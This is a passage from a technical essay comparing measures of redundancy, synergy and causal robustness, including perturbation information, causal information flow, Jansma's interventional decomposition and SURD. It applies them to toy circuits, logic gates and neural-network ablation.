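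We would expect the pattern in the mice if the choice depended on both neurons, but it could also occur if the choice depended on neither. A lapse of attention might weaken the signal in the recorded neurons and, separately, in whatever controls the licking. Weaker signals alone can reduce the share of information that is redundant. If two neurons make independent errors and are each right 90% of the time, 72% of their joint information is redundant, but the share falls to 51% if each is right only 60% of the time.

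A classifier given only the redundant share of each pair's information told correct from incorrect conditions 88% of the time, compared with 68% for the synergistic share. It sorted values calculated over whole sets of trials, so this doesn't mean redundancy predicted individual choices. Silencing one neuron of a linked pair, then the other, then both, would test whether the redundancy protects the choice.

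### Information under perturbation

In 1999, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed measuring redundancy by disturbing a system. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* describes their framework, which uses the mutual information between groups of elements and an output. The experimenter injects random, unrelated values into a group of units and measures how much the output then reveals about those values. Writing I_P for this information under perturbation, the redundancy of n units is

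R = Σ I_P(uᵢ : output) − I_P(u₁, …, uₙ : output).

An unused copy isn't counted, because randomising it doesn't change the output. For the other circuits, the result depends on how the undisturbed unit behaves. The table gives R in bits when the injected values are +1 or −1.

| State of the undisturbed unit | A: parallel backup | B: unused copy | C: dormant backup | D: opposed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
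| Silent (0) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carrying the message | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the other unit is silent, both kinds of backup score above zero and the unused copy scores zero. But D also scores 1 bit, even though u₂ alone makes its output wrong every time, because mutual information is as high for a perfectly reversed answer as for a correct one.

If the other unit keeps transmitting the message, the measure doesn't detect the dormant backup, because u₁ never becomes inactive. The parallel backup scores slightly below zero because each unit of A then has only partial control over the output (0.19 bits), while the two together have 0.5 bits of control.

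Tononi and colleagues also wanted to measure degeneracy, or partly overlapping functions. Their measure compares groups of every size with the whole:

D = Σₖ [average I_P for groups of k units − (k/n) × I_P for all n units].

For two units, this measure is exactly half of R, so it adds nothing for the circuits here. *Degeneracy* reports that in larger simulated networks, degeneracy rose with complexity, a mixture of specialisation and integration. It also reports that when the firing of all the neurons was closely correlated, redundancy was high but complexity was low.

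### Causal information flow and robustness

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define the strength of a causal effect by what happens when an experimenter sets a variable, as opposed to observing it. Ay and Krakauer (2007), in *Geometric robustness theory and biological networks*, apply this idea to the loss of components. Let T(o|u₁, u₂) be the probability that a circuit outputs o when its units have the values u₁ and u₂. The information flow from u₂ to the output is

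flow = Σ p(u₁, u₂) T(o|u₁, u₂) log₂ [T(o|u₁, u₂) / Σ p(u₂′) T(o|u₁, u₂′)],

where the outer sum runs over u₁, u₂ and o, and the inner one over the possible values u₂′. The bottom of the fraction describes a circuit in which u₂ takes random values unrelated to u₁. In A, randomising u₂ leaves the output correct three-quarters of the time, so the flow is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. In B, C and D it makes no difference, and the flow from u₂ is zero.

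Ay and Krakauer then define robustness to the loss of a unit as the flow from that unit minus the damage caused by losing it. They measure the damage as the KL divergence between the intact output and the output after the loss. They include the flow because a system trivially survives the loss of a part it doesn't use.

Their definition of damage assumes that the rest of the system adapts to the loss as well as possible. In all four circuits, the output could compensate perfectly for losing u₁ by learning to read u₂, so the damage is zero. The last row of the table instead uses the system's behaviour before it adapts, which their paper also describes and which corresponds to ordinary ablation.

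| In bits | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow from u₁ | 0.415 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flow from u₂ | 0.415 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robustness to losing u₁, with ideal adaptation | 0.415 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness to losing u₁, with no adaptation | 0.415 | 0 | 1 | −∞ |

With ideal adaptation, the circuit with the unused copy looks as robust as the one with the dormant backup. Without adaptation, the four circuits get four different values, because the measure combines an estimate of how much u₁ was contributing with a direct test of what happens when u₁ is removed. D gets minus infinity because its output after the removal assigns zero probability to the right answer.

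Ay and Krakauer prove that robustness can't exceed the mutual information between the lost units and the remaining ones. The bound also holds without adaptation, because the lack of adaptation can only increase the damage. In their framework, shared information is therefore necessary for a backup, but the circuits show that it isn't sufficient.

The size of the score is harder to interpret. When many copies contribute to an output, each has little effect on it, so the flow from each is small. Ay and Krakauer consider an output that reads one of N identical inputs at random. The flow from each input is 0.415 bits with two inputs and 0.07 bits with ten. Their overall robustness score, averaged over random losses, first rises and then falls as copies are added, even though a system with more copies is less likely to lose all of them.

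### Decomposing the effects of interventions

None of these measures divides an effect into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Jansma (2025) does this in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* by keeping the structure of PID but replacing the information in each group of units with the group's effect on the output.

Jansma starts from the *maximal average causal effect*, the largest change in the average output Y that an experimenter can produce by setting a group of units S to different values:

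MACE(S) = max over x, x′ of E[Y | do(S = x)] − E[Y | do(S = x′)].

Here E is the average over inputs, and "do" means that the experimenter imposes the values. Units outside S behave as usual. The redundant effect of several groups is the smallest of their individual effects, by analogy with minimum mutual information. The remaining parts follow by subtraction, which mathematicians call Möbius inversion. For two units:

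Red = min[MACE(u₁), MACE(u₂)]

Unq(uᵢ) = MACE(uᵢ) − Red

Syn = MACE(u₁, u₂) − MACE(u₁) − MACE(u₂) + Red

No part can be negative, because controlling more units never reduces the largest effect an experimenter can have.

Logic gates show how the result depends on a unit's surroundings. Suppose two inputs are independently 1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise.

| Gate | Effect of one input | Effect of both | Redundant | Synergistic |
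|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − p | 1 | 1 − p | p |
| AND | p | 1 | p | 1 − p |
| XOR | \|1 − 2p\| | 1 | \|1 − 2p\| | 1 − \|1 − 2p\| |

If p is small, switching on either input to an OR gate usually changes the output, because the other input is usually 0. Most of the effect is then redundant. If p is large, the other input is usually 1, so changing the output generally requires setting both inputs to 0, and most of the effect is synergistic. If a gate copies its first input, the whole effect is unique to that input.

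Jansma also applies the method to a small language model that rates the sentiment of a sentence. The units are words added to openings such as "this movie is", and the effect is the change in the model's positivity score. Since this change can be positive or negative, Jansma keeps its sign and defines the redundant part as the strongest effect that every word can produce alone.

In an invented example, adding "not" lowers the score by 2, adding "bad" lowers it by 3, and adding "not bad" raises it by 1. The redundant part is −2, a further −1 is unique to "bad", and the synergy must be +4 for the parts to add up to 1. Across 25 sentence openings, Jansma found negative redundancy and positive synergy for "not bad". Jansma also found strong negative redundancy for "horribly bad" and, for "really bad", a strong negative effect unique to "bad". These results match what the phrases mean, but they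 concern words in the input and don't show whether parts of the model can replace one another.

### Jansma's decomposition in the four circuits

In circuit A, setting u₁ to +1 gives an average output of 0.5, because the output is +1 when u₂ is also +1 and is otherwise equally likely to be +1 or −1. Setting u₁ to −1 gives an average of −0.5, so the effect of u₁ is 1. The effect of u₂ is also 1. Setting both from −1 to +1 changes the output from −1 to +1, an effect of 2. A therefore has a redundant effect of 1 and a synergistic effect of 1. In B, C and D, setting u₁ has an effect of 2 and setting u₂ has no effect, so the entire effect is unique to u₁.

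The method therefore distinguishes the parallel backup from the unused copy, which no measure based on recordings of these circuits can do. But it misses the dormant backup because it tests u₂ while u₁ is intact. Including 0 among the imposed values doesn't help, because u₁ still works when only u₂ is tested.

Even in A, the redundant part isn't evidence of a backup. If the output were the average of the two units, (u₁ + u₂)/2, each unit would have an effect of 1 and both together an effect of 2. The decomposition would again be 1 redundant and 1 synergistic, even though the two contributions only add up and losing either one halves the signal. An AND gate with p = ½ also splits evenly between redundancy and synergy. Redundant causal power means that an experimenter can change the output through either unit, not that the network can keep its output right with either unit alone.

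The minimum rule causes this problem even in one of Jansma's own examples. Two chemicals each form a product separately, at rates of 10 and 1, and can also combine to form it at a rate k₃. When k₃ is zero, the chemicals don't interact. Yet increasing both from one unit to two gives an effect that is 0.82 unique to the faster chemical, 0.09 redundant and 0.09 synergistic. If the two rates were equal, none of the effect would be unique to either chemical.

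Changing the context can reveal more. Jansma applies the method to cellular automata, rows of cells that update according to their neighbours, and compares random surroundings with surroundings fixed at zero. The equivalent for the circuits is to measure each unit's effect while the other is silent. In the last row of the table, each effect also keeps its sign, measured as the output when a unit is set to +1 minus the output when it is set to −1, and effects with opposite signs count as having nothing in common.

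| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other unit intact | Red 1, Syn 1 | Unq(u₁) 2 | Unq(u₁) 2 | Unq(u₁) 2 |
| Other unit silent | Red 2 | Unq(u₁) 2 | Red 2 | Red 2 |
| Other unit silent, signed | Red 2 | Unq(u₁) 2 | Red 2 | Unq(u₁) 2, Unq(u₂) −2, Syn 2 |

Silencing the other unit reveals the dormant backup, and keeping the signs distinguishes the backup from the opposed weights. Comparing the top and bottom rows then distinguishes all four circuits. The signs also matter for XOR. When one input is 0, the other fully determines the output, so the unsigned method gives pure redundancy even though both inputs are necessary. The signed method adds a synergy of −1 because switching on both inputs cancels their effects.

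### Can a decomposition of recordings be causal?

Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, had already proposed a decomposition that they call causal but compute only from recordings. Their method, SURD, measures how much the past values of several variables reveal about the future of another. For each possible future value, it ranks the variables and their combinations by how informative they are, and assigns the successive increases in information to redundant, unique and synergistic causality. It also reports a "causality leak", the uncertainty about the future that remains after accounting for all the recorded variables.

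The SURD paper gives practical reasons for avoiding interventions. Experiments can be expensive, unethical or impossible, and nobody can intervene in past events such as the 2008 stock market. An intervention may also force a system out of its natural state, so that the result no longer describes its normal behaviour. The paper tests SURD and four other methods on 17 systems, including predators and prey, turbulent flow and simulated chains of causes. Only SURD's results were consistent with the known dependencies in all 17.

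Jansma objects that a measure of causality must involve interventions, because different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution, as the four circuits do. SURD assigns 1 bit of redundant causality to u₁ and u₂ in all four, including B, where u₂ causes nothing. If the copies in B are noisy, it still assigns the pair 0.32 bits.

One of the 17 tests has the same weakness. It contains two identical variables that both influence a third, and SURD correctly labels their influence as redundant. But if the third variable depended on only one of them, the recordings could be the same, and SURD's label would be wrong.

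Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán (2025) state the assumptions behind their approach in a later paper, *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery*. One is *faithfulness*, which means that any statistical independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than coincidence. Exact copies violate it. In B, u₁ alone determines the output, but someone who already knows u₂ learns nothing more about the output from u₁. The assumption therefore fails in the case where an experimenter needs to tell a working unit from its copy.

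The two sides also disagree about which kinds of redundancy to count. SURD considers redundancy among individual variables, but not between one variable and a pair of others. Jansma found substantial redundancy of that kind in cellular automata, and argues that leaving it out mixes different kinds of causality together. Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán reply that they mean something different by redundancy than PID does, and that their version stays practical with many variables. For nine variables, they say their method has 512 causal terms, while a full PID has about 3 × 10⁴¹. Jansma regards the rapid growth in the number of PID terms as "a feature, not a bug", because the number of ways to share an influence does grow that fast.

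For neural networks, Jansma has the stronger case. Most of the practical objections to interventions don't apply, since an experimenter can easily overwrite a unit's activity, run the network again and restore the unit. The concern about unnatural states still applies, but it is a reason to choose interventions carefully and compare several. Recordings can't replace interventions for finding out what happens after a unit fails.

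### The cost and choice of interventions

Jansma considers the full decomposition practical for up to about five variables. The number of settings to measure also grows quickly with the number of units. If an experimenter can leave each unit alone or set it to one of two values, five units have 3⁵ = 243 possible settings, and the 12 attention heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have 3¹² = 531,441. Estimating the average output for each setting requires running the network on many inputs.

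With five units, the decomposition has 7,579 parts but only 31 effects can be measured, so most of the detail comes from the rule for redundancy, as in PID. Jansma chose the minimum rule for its simplicity and expects others to propose alternatives.

The results also depend on which values the experimenter may impose. Suppose a unit's activity normally lies between 0 and 1, and the unit adds 0.01 times that activity to the output, so its largest normal effect is 0.01. If the experimenter may set the activity to 1,000, the effect is 10, and a negligible unit appears to dominate the output. Restricting interventions to values that occur naturally avoids this but, like resample ablation, hides the backup in circuit C.

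The choice of outcome matters as much. Suppose one unit carries a message M, which is equally often +1 and −1, and a second unit, which is always +1, multiplies it. Setting the second unit to −1 makes every answer wrong, but the average output stays at zero, so the unit's maximal average causal effect is zero. Jansma points out that the same method can decompose other measures of causal strength. When searching for backups, a better choice would be how much accuracy falls compared with the intact network, measured both with and without the unit that the backup is supposed to replace.
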